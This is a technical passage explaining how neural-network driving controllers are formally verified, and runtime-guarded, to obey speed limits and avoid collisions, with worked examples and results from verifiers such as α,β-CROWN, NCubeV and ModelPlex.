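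Larger networks have too many cases to list, since *n* ReLUs can produce up to 2^*n* of them. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to avoid splitting into cases wherever possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. The inequalities describe a counterexample, such as an input in *X* with *u* > *L*. Reluplex gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and at first allows the output to differ from what the ReLU would compute. It then corrects these mismatches one at a time. If this neither finds a counterexample nor rules one out, it assumes that a ReLU is active or inactive, and tries the other mode if the assumption leads to a contradiction. If every possibility ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property is proved.

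Reluplex's developers tested it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, among other properties, that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. A later tool, Marabou, started as a new implementation of Reluplex, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024).

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) used Marabou on a steering network with over 20,000 nodes. The network receives the car's current sideways position *x* and its previous one *y*, and outputs a change in sideways speed, *s*. They needed to prove that |*s* + 2*x* − *y*| < 1.25 whenever *x* and *y* are both within 3.25 units of the road's centre. Like *u* ≤ *L*, this rule compares an output with inputs. They note that verifiers based on simple ranges can't handle such rules, because these verifiers only calculate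 which region of outputs a region of inputs leads to.

An extra connection can avoid this problem by carrying *L* unchanged to the end of the network, where one more layer computes *u* − *L*. The verifier then only has to show that a single output is never positive. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that use this method for an aircraft taxiing controller.

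### Drawing straight lines around each ReLU

Splitting is exact but slow. Linear bound propagation instead replaces each undecided ReLU with two straight lines, one that never goes above it and one that never goes below it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, explain how it works. For a ReLU whose input *z* lies between −17 and 14, as *L* − 0.5*g* does here, the lines are

α*z* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ (14/31)(*z* + 17)

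where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and α sets the slope of the lower line. Because only straight lines remain, a program can combine them through the layers and obtain a bound in terms of the network's inputs.

Whether the proof succeeds depends on the slope α. In the example, *u* − *L* = −ReLU(*z*) ≤ −α*z*, which is at most 17α. A slope of 1 gives a bound of 17, which is too loose to prove the rule, while a slope of 0 gives a bound of 0, which proves it without splitting. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes automatically, using the same kind of step-by-step improvement that trains networks.

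Sometimes no choice of slope is enough to prove a property. Suppose we want to prove that the network never commands a negative speed. The true minimum is 0, but from the upper line we can only conclude that *u* is at least −3.3, at *L* = 8 and *g* = 0. That improves on the −6 from plain ranges but still doesn't prove the property. Splitting this one ReLU into two cases does. When the ReLU is active, *u* is 0.5*g*, and when it is inactive, *u* is *L*, neither of which is ever negative. Verifiers compute a bound, split a ReLU if the bound is too loose, and repeat for each part, a method called "branch and bound."

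Splitting brings a complication of its own. In the active case, *u* − *L* equals 0.5*g* − *L*. Over the whole of *X* this can be as large as 17, at *L* = 8 and *g* = 50, but that input belongs to the inactive case. Older bound propagation methods had no way to use the condition that separates the cases. The β-CROWN method of Wang and colleagues adds a multiple of the condition to the bound:

*u* − *L* ≤ 0.5*g* − *L* + β(*L* − 0.5*g*), with β ≥ 0

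In the active case, *L* − 0.5*g* is never negative, so the added term can only raise the right-hand side and the inequality still holds. At β = 1, the terms on the right cancel and the bound is 0. Previous tools handled such conditions with linear programming, and β-CROWN was up to a thousand times faster. α-CROWN and β-CROWN together form the core of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that was still using this approach in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. It runs on graphics processors and handles many network parts other than ReLUs.

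### What the verifier's answer means

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. The plain ranges in the worked example are sound, so they never certify a network that can command more than the limit, but they are incomplete because they failed to certify a network that never does. Case-splitting is both sound and complete. Linear bounds alone are incomplete, but branching makes them complete for ReLU networks because every ReLU eventually ends up in a known mode.

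For a speed limit, soundness matters much more than completeness, because an unsound verifier could approve a network that commands more than the limit. An incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown" for a network that obeys the limit, and the engineer can then try a slower tool or train a network that is easier to verify.

These definitions describe the algorithm, but the program that implements it may have bugs. A false "proved" is harder to detect than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark built to catch such errors, with known answers for 100 problems, 50 that have a counterexample and 50 that don't. They would eventually like verifiers to output proofs that can be checked separately.

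Rounding can also make a network exceed a limit it was proved to obey. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), which describes a standard language for writing these queries, notes that verifiers often treat a network's numbers as exact real numbers, while computers run the network with limited precision. A network proved to command at most 14 m/s might actually output 14.000001. This makes no difference on the road, but it strictly breaks the rule. Proving *u* ≤ *L* − 0.01 instead would normally leave enough room for rounding. Version 2.0 of the language lets users state which kind of numbers they mean.

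### A cruise controller that was learned and then verified

The published example closest to a speed limit is probably a study of adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed set by the driver and slows down for a car in front. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, trained networks to imitate a conventional controller and checked them with their own tool, NeVer2. They had no driving simulator, so they drew random inputs and recorded the controller's response to each, collecting a million samples for each of 16 safety-distance settings.

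Each network receives the car's speed, the relative speed of the car in front and the distance to it, and outputs an acceleration. The researchers trained three designs, the smallest with 30 hidden neurons and the largest with 90, and tested three properties:

- The acceleration always stays between −3 and 1 m/s².
- The car never accelerates when it is too close to the car in front.
- The car never brakes when it is far enough away.

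NeVer2 follows a whole set of inputs through the network, layer by layer. At each undecided ReLU, it either splits the set in two or encloses the result in a slightly larger shape. Splitting every time is complete, meaning it can prove any property that is true. Enclosing is faster but can make a true property look false. A mixed setting splits for only one or two neurons per layer.

The acceleration bounds held for all three networks. Both distance properties failed for all three, even with the complete setting, so these were real violations. The researchers then added a tolerance of 20 metres, so that the properties applied only when the car was clearly too close or clearly far enough away. The complete setting now gave mixed results:

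| Property | 20 + 10 neurons | 50 + 40 neurons | 20 + 20 + 20 + 10 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration within bounds | proved | proved | proved |
| No accelerating when too close | violated | violated | proved |
| No braking when far enough away | proved | violated | violated |

Every check took less than a minute. The complete setting proved two distance properties, and the fast, incomplete setting failed to prove either, even though the networks were small.

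The distance results are hard to interpret because Demarchi and colleagues define the safe distance using the car's own speed, but their formulas for "too close" and "far enough" use the relative speed. Taken literally, the formulas count a car as "far enough" when it is 10 metres behind another and closing at 50 m/s, even though it should obviously brake. Unless this is a misprint, a violation may reflect a fault in the formula rather than in the network.

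None of the three properties sets a speed limit, and the networks don't receive the limit or the driver's chosen speed. The proven acceleration bound allows a car already at the limit to keep accelerating at 1 m/s², which adds 36 km/h in ten seconds. To check a limit, the researchers would have to add the limit, *L*, as an input and prove something like "the acceleration is never positive when the car's speed is at least *L*". That property would be no harder to write down than the ones they tested.

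### Building the rule into the network

Verification starts with a finished network, and if it finds a violation, engineers have to change the training and try again. It would be easier if training produced a network that obeyed the rule in the first place.

One approach is to add a penalty. A training program adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Differentiable logics turn a logical rule into an additional loss:

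total loss = ordinary loss + λ · rule loss

where λ sets the importance of the rule. "Differentiable" means that the program can calculate how a small change in each weight affects the rule loss. For *u* ≤ *L*, the rule loss could be the square of the excess speed, or 0 if there is no excess. More complicated rules need translations for "and" and "or", for instance the smaller and the larger of two scores.

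Such a penalty discourages speeding without ruling it out. Suppose the human drivers in the training data all drive at 1.02*L*, and the ordinary loss is the squared difference from their speed. The lowest total loss is then at

*u* = *L* · (1 + 0.02/(1 + λ))

With λ = 1 the network commands 1.01*L*, and with λ = 9 it commands 1.002*L*. No finite λ brings it down to *L*. Other penalties can bring it down to *L* on the training examples, but they don't guarantee anything about inputs between those examples.

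In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues tried this on a small robot car that follows a Lego road. Their network finds the centre of the track in a camera image. The rule was that slight changes to an image should barely move the predicted centre. During training, a program searched for the worst small change to each image and penalised the network for its response. This network obeyed the rule far more often than one trained without the penalty, but the researchers stress that such training doesn't guarantee that a network will obey the rule.

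They then tried several verifiers, but none provided the guarantee. α,β-CROWN needed modification to handle a network that outputs positions instead of categories. Four other tools gave errors or no definite answer. NNV did produce bounds, but for a tiny change to one image, the bounds allowed the centre to be anywhere between pixel 8 and pixel 107 of a 112-pixel-wide image. The bounds for the network trained without the penalty were almost the same.

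A more reliable approach is to design the last layer so that it can't output more than *L*. If *N* is the speed that the rest of the network proposes, the last layer can compute

*u* = min(*L*, *N*) = *L* − ReLU(*L* − *N*)

As before, *u* ≤ *L* because a ReLU is never negative. The worked network already has this form, with *N* = 0.5*g*, which is why its proof was so short. The proof doesn't depend on the weights that produce *N*, so it holds after retraining, and it would hold even if *N* came from billions of weights and a dozen cameras. The penalty offers no such guarantee because it only influences which weights the training program finds. Rounding isn't a problem because the minimum of two numbers is always exactly one of them.

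When *N* is above *L*, small changes to *N* don't affect the layer's output, so that example gives the training program no information about how to adjust the network. A smoother version multiplies *L* by a number between 0 and 1 that the network outputs, but its command is then always at least slightly below the limit. Both versions also need *L* as a numerical input, which Nvidia's Alpamayo, for instance, doesn't have. Alpamayo also outputs accelerations rather than speeds, so its last layer would need the car's speed as well as the limit.

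To enforce only *u* ≤ *L*, capping the command in the last layer is easier than verifying the network, and it works for networks of any size. Verification is still useful for networks that engineers can't change and for properties that a cap can't enforce, such as keeping the command steady when the camera image changes slightly.

### Why a legal command is not enough

None of these proofs ensures that the car itself stays within the limit, because it can be travelling faster than the network commands. At the village sign, for example, the command was already 50 km/h while the car was still braking from 80.

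The effect of a command also depends on the software that carries it out. Prebet and colleagues found this with the networks originally supplied for their highway simulator. According to the written specification, the "brake" command always slowed a moving car. In the simulator, it only lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller adjusted the car's speed towards that target. With the car at 10 m/s and the target at 20 m/s, "brake" set the target to 15 m/s, so the car sped up. To apply their safety conditions, the researchers had to train a new network whose commands set the acceleration directly.

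## Proving that the car itself stays below the limit

A proof that the car stays below the limit has to cover both the network's commands and their effect on the car's motion. Ten times a second, the network might receive the current speed and output an acceleration. The acceleration changes the speed, which becomes part of the network's next input. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop, and closed-loop verification means proving a property of the network and the moving car together.

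Checking one step at a time isn't enough, because a harmless-looking command can make a later violation unavoidable. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that is still clear of an obstacle but already too fast to stop in time. Similarly, the car doing 80 km/h ten metres before the village sign was already too fast to slow to the limit by the time it reached the sign.

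Researchers have two main ways to prove that the car stays below the limit. They can compute every state the car could reach, step by step, up to a fixed time, or they can find a condition that, once true, stays true after every step.

### Following every possible drive at once

The step-by-step method starts from a range of speeds and positions. It computes the reachable set after one control cycle, meaning all the states the car could then be in, then uses that set to compute the next one. If no set contains a speed above the limit, the car obeys the limit for all the cycles computed.

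As with a single network, tools usually compute sets that are somewhat too large. In a closed loop, the excess from one step becomes part of the starting set for the next, so it can grow.

A small example shows how quickly a crude tool's overestimate can grow. The limit *L* is 13.89 m/s (50 km/h), and a controller sets the acceleration to 0.5(*L* − *v*), where *v* is the car's speed. Each 0.1-second cycle closes 5% of the gap between the speed and the limit, so a car that starts below the limit never exceeds it. The starting speed can be anywhere between 13.0 and 13.8 m/s, which gives accelerations from 0.045 to 0.445 m/s². A crude tool adds the largest acceleration to the largest speed and gets a maximum of 13.84 m/s after one cycle. The true maximum is 13.80 m/s, because only a car starting at 13.0 m/s accelerates that hard. After three cycles the tool's maximum is 13.93 m/s, so it can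 no longer rule out speeding. After 50 cycles, or five seconds, its range of possible speeds is about 9 m/s wide, while the true range has shrunk to 0.06 m/s.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) traces this loss to discarded correlations between variables and between time steps. The paper's tool, CLIPPER, starts with the crude method and, where a check fails, switches to formulas that express later states in terms of the starting state. Keeping *L* as a symbol made the proof for the tiny network succeed in much the same way. A further loss, called wrapping error, occurs because CLIPPER stores each set of states as a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the true set is tilted, the corners of the box include states that the car can't reach.

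### Five seconds of cruise control

The standard test for such tools is the annual ARCH competition, which includes an adaptive cruise control problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a car with a set speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h) following another that is 79 to 100 metres ahead and slightly faster. The car in front suddenly brakes. A neural network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the acceleration of the car behind, issuing a new command every 0.1 seconds. The tools must prove that for five seconds the gap never falls below 10 metres plus the distance the car behind covers in 1.4 seconds.

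All four tools in the 2026 competition proved that the car stays below the limit, in 0.12 to 3.2 seconds. The fastest, immrax, treated the network as reacting continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds, so it analyzed a slightly different system. Akinwande and colleagues tested a version in which the cars' motion also advances in discrete steps. CLIPPER took 0.5 seconds on this version, four other tools took 10 to 111 seconds, and a fifth reached no conclusion.

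The property concerns distance. The same network couldn't pass a test of "never exceed the set speed", because the problem lets the car start at up to 30.2 m/s, which may be too fast before the network acts. A somewhat higher bound, such as 31 m/s, would be a fair test, and the tools could check it against the reachable sets they already compute.

The bigger limitation is that the proof covers only five seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s travels 150 metres. A half-hour trip has 18,000 control cycles instead of 50, which gives the errors more chances to build up. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that errors build up this way in another problem, where a network balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds. Only one tool, CORA, solved it, and only for a smaller set of starting states. Splitting the starting set into pieces helps but takes a lot of computing time. CROWN-Reach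 had to split a drone problem into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour to prove a property of five seconds of flight.

The competition includes a speed limit for a spacecraft docking with another craft. The limit is 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre between them, so it falls as the spacecraft gets closer. The simulated approaches appeared to stay within the limit, but CORA's reachable set "explodes over time", and no tool proved the property for the required 40 seconds, though JuliaReach did when the range of starting velocities was halved. Sasaki and colleagues mainly blame the nonlinear form of the limit, since the motion and the network are fairly simple.

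### When the sets stop growing

A step-by-step computation can sometimes give a guarantee that holds for all time. If the set of possible states after one step lies entirely inside the set before it, all later sets must lie inside that earlier set too, and the tool can stop.

Kresse and colleagues used this test on cruise control, with learned controllers that divide the possible inputs into finitely many cells and assign one fixed action to each. The tool can therefore look up the exact action instead of estimating a range. When it found a possible collision, it worked backwards to an earlier moment when a different action would still have helped, and changed the action for that cell. It repaired all five controllers they had trained, taking 19 seconds on average and changing about an eighth of the cells. The sets settled within 200 steps each time, so the repaired controllers never hit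 a car in front that drives at constant speed, however long the trip. The same method certified three controllers for the spacecraft task up to docking.

Whether the sets settle depends partly on the starting set. In the example with *L* = 13.89, speeds that start between 13.0 and 13.8 keep rising towards the limit for ever, so no set lies inside the one before. But if we start with all speeds from 0 to *L*, one cycle turns them into speeds from 0.05*L* to *L*. Because that range lies inside the first, we can prove in a single step that the car never speeds.

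### A condition that every cycle preserves

The range from 0 to *L* works because "*v* is at most *L*" is an invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and every step preserves it. Once we have an invariant, we can skip computing reachable sets and only need to know which commands preserve it.

The toy controller in the first section preserved it by never picking an acceleration above (50 − *v*)/0.1. For any limit *L*, and a control cycle that lasts at most *T* seconds, the condition on the commanded acceleration *a* is

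*a* ≤ (*L* − *v*)/*T*

If the car is travelling at 13.80 m/s, with a limit of 13.89 m/s and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, the network may command an acceleration of at most 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 m/s². At exactly 13.89 m/s, it may only command the car to hold its speed or brake.

Because the acceleration is steady within a cycle, the car is fastest at the start or the end, so it doesn't exceed *L* in between either. As in the toy case, every cycle that begins at a legal speed also ends at one, and the next cycle begins at that speed. This kind of argument, called induction, doesn't depend on the number of cycles, so it covers a trip of any length.

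The remaining proof concerns only the network. It must show that for every speed *v* from 0 to *L*, and every value of the other inputs, the commanded acceleration is at most (*L* − *v*)/*T*. For a fixed *T* this is a linear inequality, so the verifiers from the previous section can handle it. The rule suggested in that section for the cruise controllers of Demarchi and colleagues is slightly looser, because it forbids acceleration only at or above the limit. A car at 13.88 m/s could still accelerate at 1 m/s² and end the cycle at 13.98 m/s, over the limit.

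The condition also shows how much each assumption matters. If the computer stalls and a 0.1-second cycle lasts 0.3 seconds, the car that was allowed to accelerate at 0.9 m/s² reaches 14.07 m/s, or 50.7 km/h. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity adds about 0.5 m/s², so the network may command only 0.4 m/s².

The proof needs a different invariant when the car's acceleration follows the command gradually, as it does in the ARCH model. If a car accelerating at 1 m/s² receives the command 0, it still gains about 0.5 m/s before the acceleration dies away. A car exactly at the limit may therefore be about to break it, whatever the network does next. The invariant has to include the speed the car would still gain if the command were 0. In this model that means using *v* + *a*/2 in place of *v*, where *a* is now the car's present acceleration, and keeping the command at or below (*L* − *v* − *a*/2)/*T*.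 The sum *v* + *a*/2 rises no faster than the command allows, and the car's speed always moves towards the sum, so if both start at or below *L*, both stay there.

### Slowing down before the sign

A lower limit ahead needs a second invariant, and the braking limit from the German motorway rule supplies it. If the new limit is *L*′, the distance to the sign *d*, and the braking that the car can rely on *b*, the condition is

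*v*² ≤ *L*′² + 2*bd*

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h at 2 m/s² takes (13.89² − 8.33²)/4 = 30.9 metres. At the sign, *d* is 0, so the condition becomes *v* ≤ *L*′.

To preserve the condition, the network has to choose an acceleration for which it still holds at the end of the cycle:

(*v* + *aT*)² ≤ *L*′² + 2*b*(*d* − *vT* − *aT*²/2)

The last bracket is the distance that will then remain. At 50 km/h the car covers 1.39 metres per cycle, so it may hold its speed for another cycle only if the sign is at least 32.3 metres away. At 31.5 metres it has to start slowing down.

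If the network brakes at exactly *b*, both sides of the inequality shrink by the same amount, so the condition still holds. The network therefore always has at least one permitted choice. The simpler condition "stay at or below 50 until the sign" does not guarantee this, because a car can satisfy it and still be unable to slow down in time.

The induction then runs as before, and on a road with many signs the car has to satisfy the condition for each one ahead. Information about each sign must reach the car early enough, and the car must be able to brake at the assumed rate. If it starts slowing 30.9 metres before the sign but brakes at only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, it passes the sign at 36 km/h. On a dry road, cars can brake several times harder than 2 m/s², so the braking assumption is most likely to fail on ice.

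### Getting a computer to check the argument

These two invariants are short enough to check by hand. For longer arguments, researchers can use differential dynamic logic, or dL, a formal language for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks proofs written in it. In dL, the argument for a constant limit proves the formula

*T* > 0 ∧ *v* ≤ *L* → [(*a* := ∗; ?(*a* ≤ (*L* − *v*)/*T*); *t* := 0; *v*′ = *a*, *t*′ = 1 & *t* ≤ *T*)∗] *v* ≤ *L*

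The part in round brackets after the arrow describes one cycle. The controller picks any acceleration (*a* := ∗), and the test after the question mark discards those that are too high. A clock *t* starts at 0. The speed *v* then changes at rate *a* for at most *T* seconds, where *v*′ means the rate of change of *v*. The star at the end repeats the cycle any number of times, and the square brackets mean that whatever follows them holds after every possible run. A run may end partway through a cycle, so the formula also covers the moments between the controller's choices.

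The formula describes every controller that passes the test, from a cautious one to one that always accelerates as hard as the test allows. Researchers call such a description a control envelope. Prebet and colleagues recommend making envelopes as permissive as safety allows, so that one proof covers many controllers. But the formula alone doesn't establish whether a particular neural network is one of them.

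### From the envelope to the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, close this gap with a method called VerSAILLE. It takes a control envelope that someone has already proved safe in dL, along with its invariant. An existing technique, ModelPlex, turns the envelope into a formula that accepts or rejects an action in a given state. VerSAILLE then asks a neural network verifier whether

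invariant → the formula accepts the network's action

is true for every input. For a constant speed limit, this would be

0 ≤ *v* ≤ *L* → *a* ≤ (*L* − *v*)/*T*

which is the query we reached by hand. If the verifier proves it, the network does only what the envelope allows, and the proof about the envelope carries over. To make this step rigorous, the researchers show that dL can express a program that behaves exactly like the network. Nobody has to reason about that program directly, because the verifier does the work outside dL. After retraining, only the query has to be checked again.

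Their main example is a car approaching another that drives at constant speed. The invariant is that the gap *p* is positive and *v*² ≤ 2*Bp*, where *v* is the relative speed and *B* the maximum braking. This is the condition for a lower limit with *L*′ = 0, except that *v* has a different meaning here.

Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they can't handle squares and products like these. Teuber and colleagues therefore built NCubeV, the tool that Prebet and colleagues later used. It encloses each curved boundary between straight pieces and passes the resulting linear queries to an ordinary verifier. Some of the counterexamples the verifier returns are false alarms caused by the straight pieces, so NCubeV checks each one against the original formula. This check is manageable because a ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space.

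The researchers trained a cruise-control network with four layers of 64 neurons. Using NCubeV, they found that it chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and simulated drives from those regions ended in crashes. They retrained it twice, starting some of the practice drives in the unsafe regions. They then used NCubeV to prove the new network safe for trips of any length, except at gaps below 0.08 units, where the car would need a separate emergency brake. The proof took about two minutes. However, the model of the car sets maximum braking and acceleration to 100 each. If the units are metres and seconds, that is about ten times what a road car can do, so the result demonstrates the method more than it describes a real vehicle.

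They also tried four tools that compute reachable sets step by step, giving them only 0.009% of the states in the same problem. Only one tool proved anything, and it took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for 0.1 seconds. The tools came from the 2022 competition, and the 2026 results on the ARCH problem suggest that newer ones would do better. Newer tools would still prove safety only for a limited time unless their reachable sets settled.

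For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, NCubeV proved two of eight networks safe for level flight and found that the other six could give unsafe advice. Another network steered a simulated airship through random wind for 30,000 steps without a crash, but NCubeV found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. These actions led to trouble only after rare sequences of gusts.

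VerSAILLE's weak point is its need for someone to supply the envelope and the invariant. That took a few lines of algebra for a speed limit, but it is much harder for driving in general. Verification speed is becoming less of a problem. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved all 50 nonlinear cruise control problems in the 2026 verification competition, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Two other tools reported 17 counterexamples each, so each must have disagreed with α,β-CROWN on at least one problem.

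### What the highway study proved

Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a published highway-driving challenge. Their model has two cars on one straight lane. The other car may accelerate or brake in any way within physical limits. The self-driving car reacts at irregular intervals of at most *T* seconds, and its brakes may deliver anything between a guaranteed minimum and a maximum. KeYmaera X proved that the cars never collide, on a trip of any length, if they start far enough apart and the controller stays within the envelope. The separate proofs for following the other car and for driving ahead of it each took about 15 seconds and more than 20,000 logical steps.

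The model assumes that no car exceeds a speed *V*, so the theorem doesn't prove that the controller obeys a speed limit. When a car reaches *V*, the model sets its acceleration to zero, whatever the controller outputs. The simulator sometimes violated this assumption by producing speeds above *V* or below zero.

The networks supplied with the challenge had a "brake" command that could speed the car up, so the researchers couldn't apply the proof to them and trained two of their own. The first was the one with 538 crashes in the default simulation. When the car in front made an emergency stop, the verifier's counterexamples led to 3,593 crashes.

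They trained the second network with cars in front that often braked hard, and it completed 1,000 test drives of that kind without a crash. NCubeV then analysed it for 1.9 hours and found 11,059 regions of unsafe behaviour. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes with normal traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops. Of these, 181 and 40 respectively happened even when the car braked fully, because the simulator calculates motion in coarse time steps. The rest are good evidence that a network can complete 1,000 test drives without a crash and still make many bad decisions in other situations.

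A proof that the car obeys a speed limit would first require a model in which the car could speed. The automatic cut-off at *V* would have to be removed, at least for the self-driving car, so that *v* ≤ *L* would need proof. The envelope would need the test *a* ≤ (*L* − *v*)/*T*, plus the braking condition for lower limits ahead. The network would need the current limit, the next one and the distance to it as inputs, whereas the networks in the study receive only information about the cars.

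The query itself would be fairly simple, because these networks choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating. If "accelerate" meant 2 m/s² and a cycle lasted 0.1 seconds, the verifier would have to show that the network never chooses it when the car is within 0.2 m/s of the limit. The query doesn't involve other traffic.

Combining the speed-limit proof with the collision proof is harder. When the self-driving car is behind, its fallback is to brake, which helps it both stay below the limit and avoid a collision. When it is ahead and the other car closes in, its fallback is to accelerate. This works in the model because neither car can exceed *V*, so a car at top speed can't be caught. On a real road with a limit of 50 km/h, the car behind may be doing 60. A self-driving car that stays at 50 then avoids a collision only if the other driver slows down, and the proof would have to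 assume that the driver does.

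## Enforcing the limit with a checked guard outside the network

Engineers have to verify a network again each time they retrain it. A runtime guard avoids this by checking each commanded acceleration against the proved condition *a* ≤ (*L* − *v*)/*T* and replacing any command that is too high. As with a cap in the network's last layer, the proof doesn't depend on the weights, so it still holds after retraining and applies to networks of any size.

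Bohrer, Tan and colleagues make the same case for robots in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019). Their monitor treats the controller as a black box, so only the monitor's condition and a fallback action, such as braking, have to be correct. Both are simpler than the controller, and engineers can often keep them when the software or even the hardware changes.

Prebet and colleagues tried a guard on the first network they had trained for highway driving, which their verifier had found unsafe. They started 1,000 simulated drives from states in which braking could still prevent a crash, and made the car in front brake hard. The network crashed in 996 of the drives without the guard and never crashed with it. However, the guard only prevented collisions, and the researchers assumed that the car would obey the speed limit.

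### One control cycle with a clamp

The simplest guard is a clamp, which passes on any command up to a maximum and reduces larger ones to that maximum. For a constant speed limit it needs one line of code:

*a*_out = min(*a*_network, (*L* − *v*)/*T*)

In the previous section's example, a car doing 13.80 m/s under a limit of 13.89 m/s (50 km/h) could accelerate at no more than 0.9 m/s². If the network commands 1.5 m/s², which would take the car to 50.2 km/h, the guard sends 0.9 m/s² to the motor instead, and the car ends the cycle at exactly 50 km/h. If the network commands 1.5 m/s² again in the next cycle, the guard sends 0 and the car holds its speed.

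If a pedestrian steps out and the network commands −6 m/s², the clamp passes this on unchanged, because −6 is already the smaller of the two numbers. A speed clamp therefore never weakens the network's braking, and it can only interfere when the car needs to accelerate.

Engineers can also put a clamp inside the planner. *μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a small language for doing this in Apollo, an open-source driving system. Each rule has a triggering event, optional conditions and an action. One example sets the maximum speed to 45 km/h when the car detects a 50 sign, and the setting lasts until another rule changes it. Another raises the maximum by 10 km/h on a motorway in Madeira, where the law allows this in good weather. The clamp applies whatever maximum it is given, even one above the legal limit. It also restricts only the planned speed, while the one-line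 clamp above works from the car's measured speed.

The maximum speed can depend on more than the posted limit. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) builds a guard for adaptive cruise control based on a curve of the highest safe speed at each distance from the car in front. In its example, the car has a maximum speed of 120 km/h and can brake at 6 m/s², the car in front drives at 50 km/h, and the gap must stay above 10 metres. The car can therefore hold 120 km/h until the gap shrinks to about 42 metres, and then has to brake.

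### Switching to a backup controller

A guard can reduce an acceleration command, but some commands have no smaller version. The highway networks of Prebet and colleagues, for instance, choose between braking, holding speed and accelerating. The Simplex method handles such cases with a trusted monitor, which lets the network's command through only if it belongs to a set of commands known to be safe. Otherwise, a simple backup controller takes over, usually to brake, until the car is in a state where the network can safely have control again.

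In the previous section's braking example, a car at 50 km/h had to be slowing down by the time it was 31.5 metres from a 30 km/h sign. If the network's command would hold the car at 50 km/h there, the monitor rejects it and switches to the backup, which brakes. The monitor has to switch before the car is speeding, while the backup can still slow it to 30 km/h by the sign.

A variant called shielding uses more of the network's output, since many networks give each possible action a probability. Suppose a network gives 60% to accelerating, 30% to holding speed and 10% to braking, and the monitor rules out accelerating. A backup controller would brake, but a shield picks the most probable permitted action, which is holding speed. Prebet and colleagues tested both kinds of guard, and the car never crashed with either. The shielded car held its speed in 6.3% of time steps, while the car with the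 backup controller never did.

### A monitor generated from a proof

The guard's condition is also software, and a programmer could mistype it or base it on a wrong calculation. ModelPlex, the technique that turns a control envelope into a formula for checking actions, can generate the condition automatically from a finished dL proof. The formula compares values before and after the controller acts, marking the later ones with a plus sign. For a constant limit it would amount to

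*a*⁺ ≤ (*L* − *v*)/*T* ∧ *v*⁺ = *v*

The second part states that choosing an acceleration doesn't instantly change the speed. While the car drives, the guard inserts the measured values into the formula and checks whether it is true. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that this is enough because the proof shows that every state the model can reach from a permitted start is safe. If the model can get from one measured state to the next, the guarantee also covers the new state.

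ModelPlex can also check the car's physics. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with Simplex and notes that ModelPlex's monitors are proved correct and check whether the whole system, not just the controller, behaves as the model predicts. Suppose the guard allows 0.9 m/s² at 13.80 m/s, but the car is on a 5% downhill slope that the model leaves out. The model predicts at most 13.89 m/s after one cycle, but the speedometer shows 13.94 m/s. The mismatch shows that the proof's assumptions no longer hold, so the guard can brake. The car is already 0.2 km/h over the limit, so this check keeps the violation small but doesn't prevent it.

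A speed guard should brake when the car's speed falls outside the range its model allows. The shield that Prebet and colleagues used normally checks actions only when the surroundings behave as the model predicts. Their simulator sometimes produced speeds above the model's maximum, which would have switched the shield off, so they widened the permitted range. A speed guard with this design would stop working when the car was speeding.

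A related tool, VeriPhy, translates the monitor and the fallback into machine code and proves that the guarantee still holds after translation, even though the computer rounds numbers. Prebet and colleagues used a Python version of their monitor, which has no such proof.

A proved guard may have nothing to do with the speed limit. The best-known set of rules for such guards is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed in 2017. Its central rule sets a minimum distance to the car in front:

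*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *v*_f²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*_f is the speed of the car in front, and *ρ* is the response time. The car may accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, and then it brakes at *b* or harder, while the car in front brakes at up to *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* starts from verified control envelopes for RSS and derives specific controllers that inherit their safety guarantees.

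The posted limit doesn't appear in the formula. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and values of 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for *a*, *b* and *B*, a car doing 58 km/h behind one doing 50 km/h needs a gap of about 33 metres. If the gap is 40 metres, a guard that enforces only this rule lets the car drive at 58 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

### Safety nets for vehicles that follow waypoints

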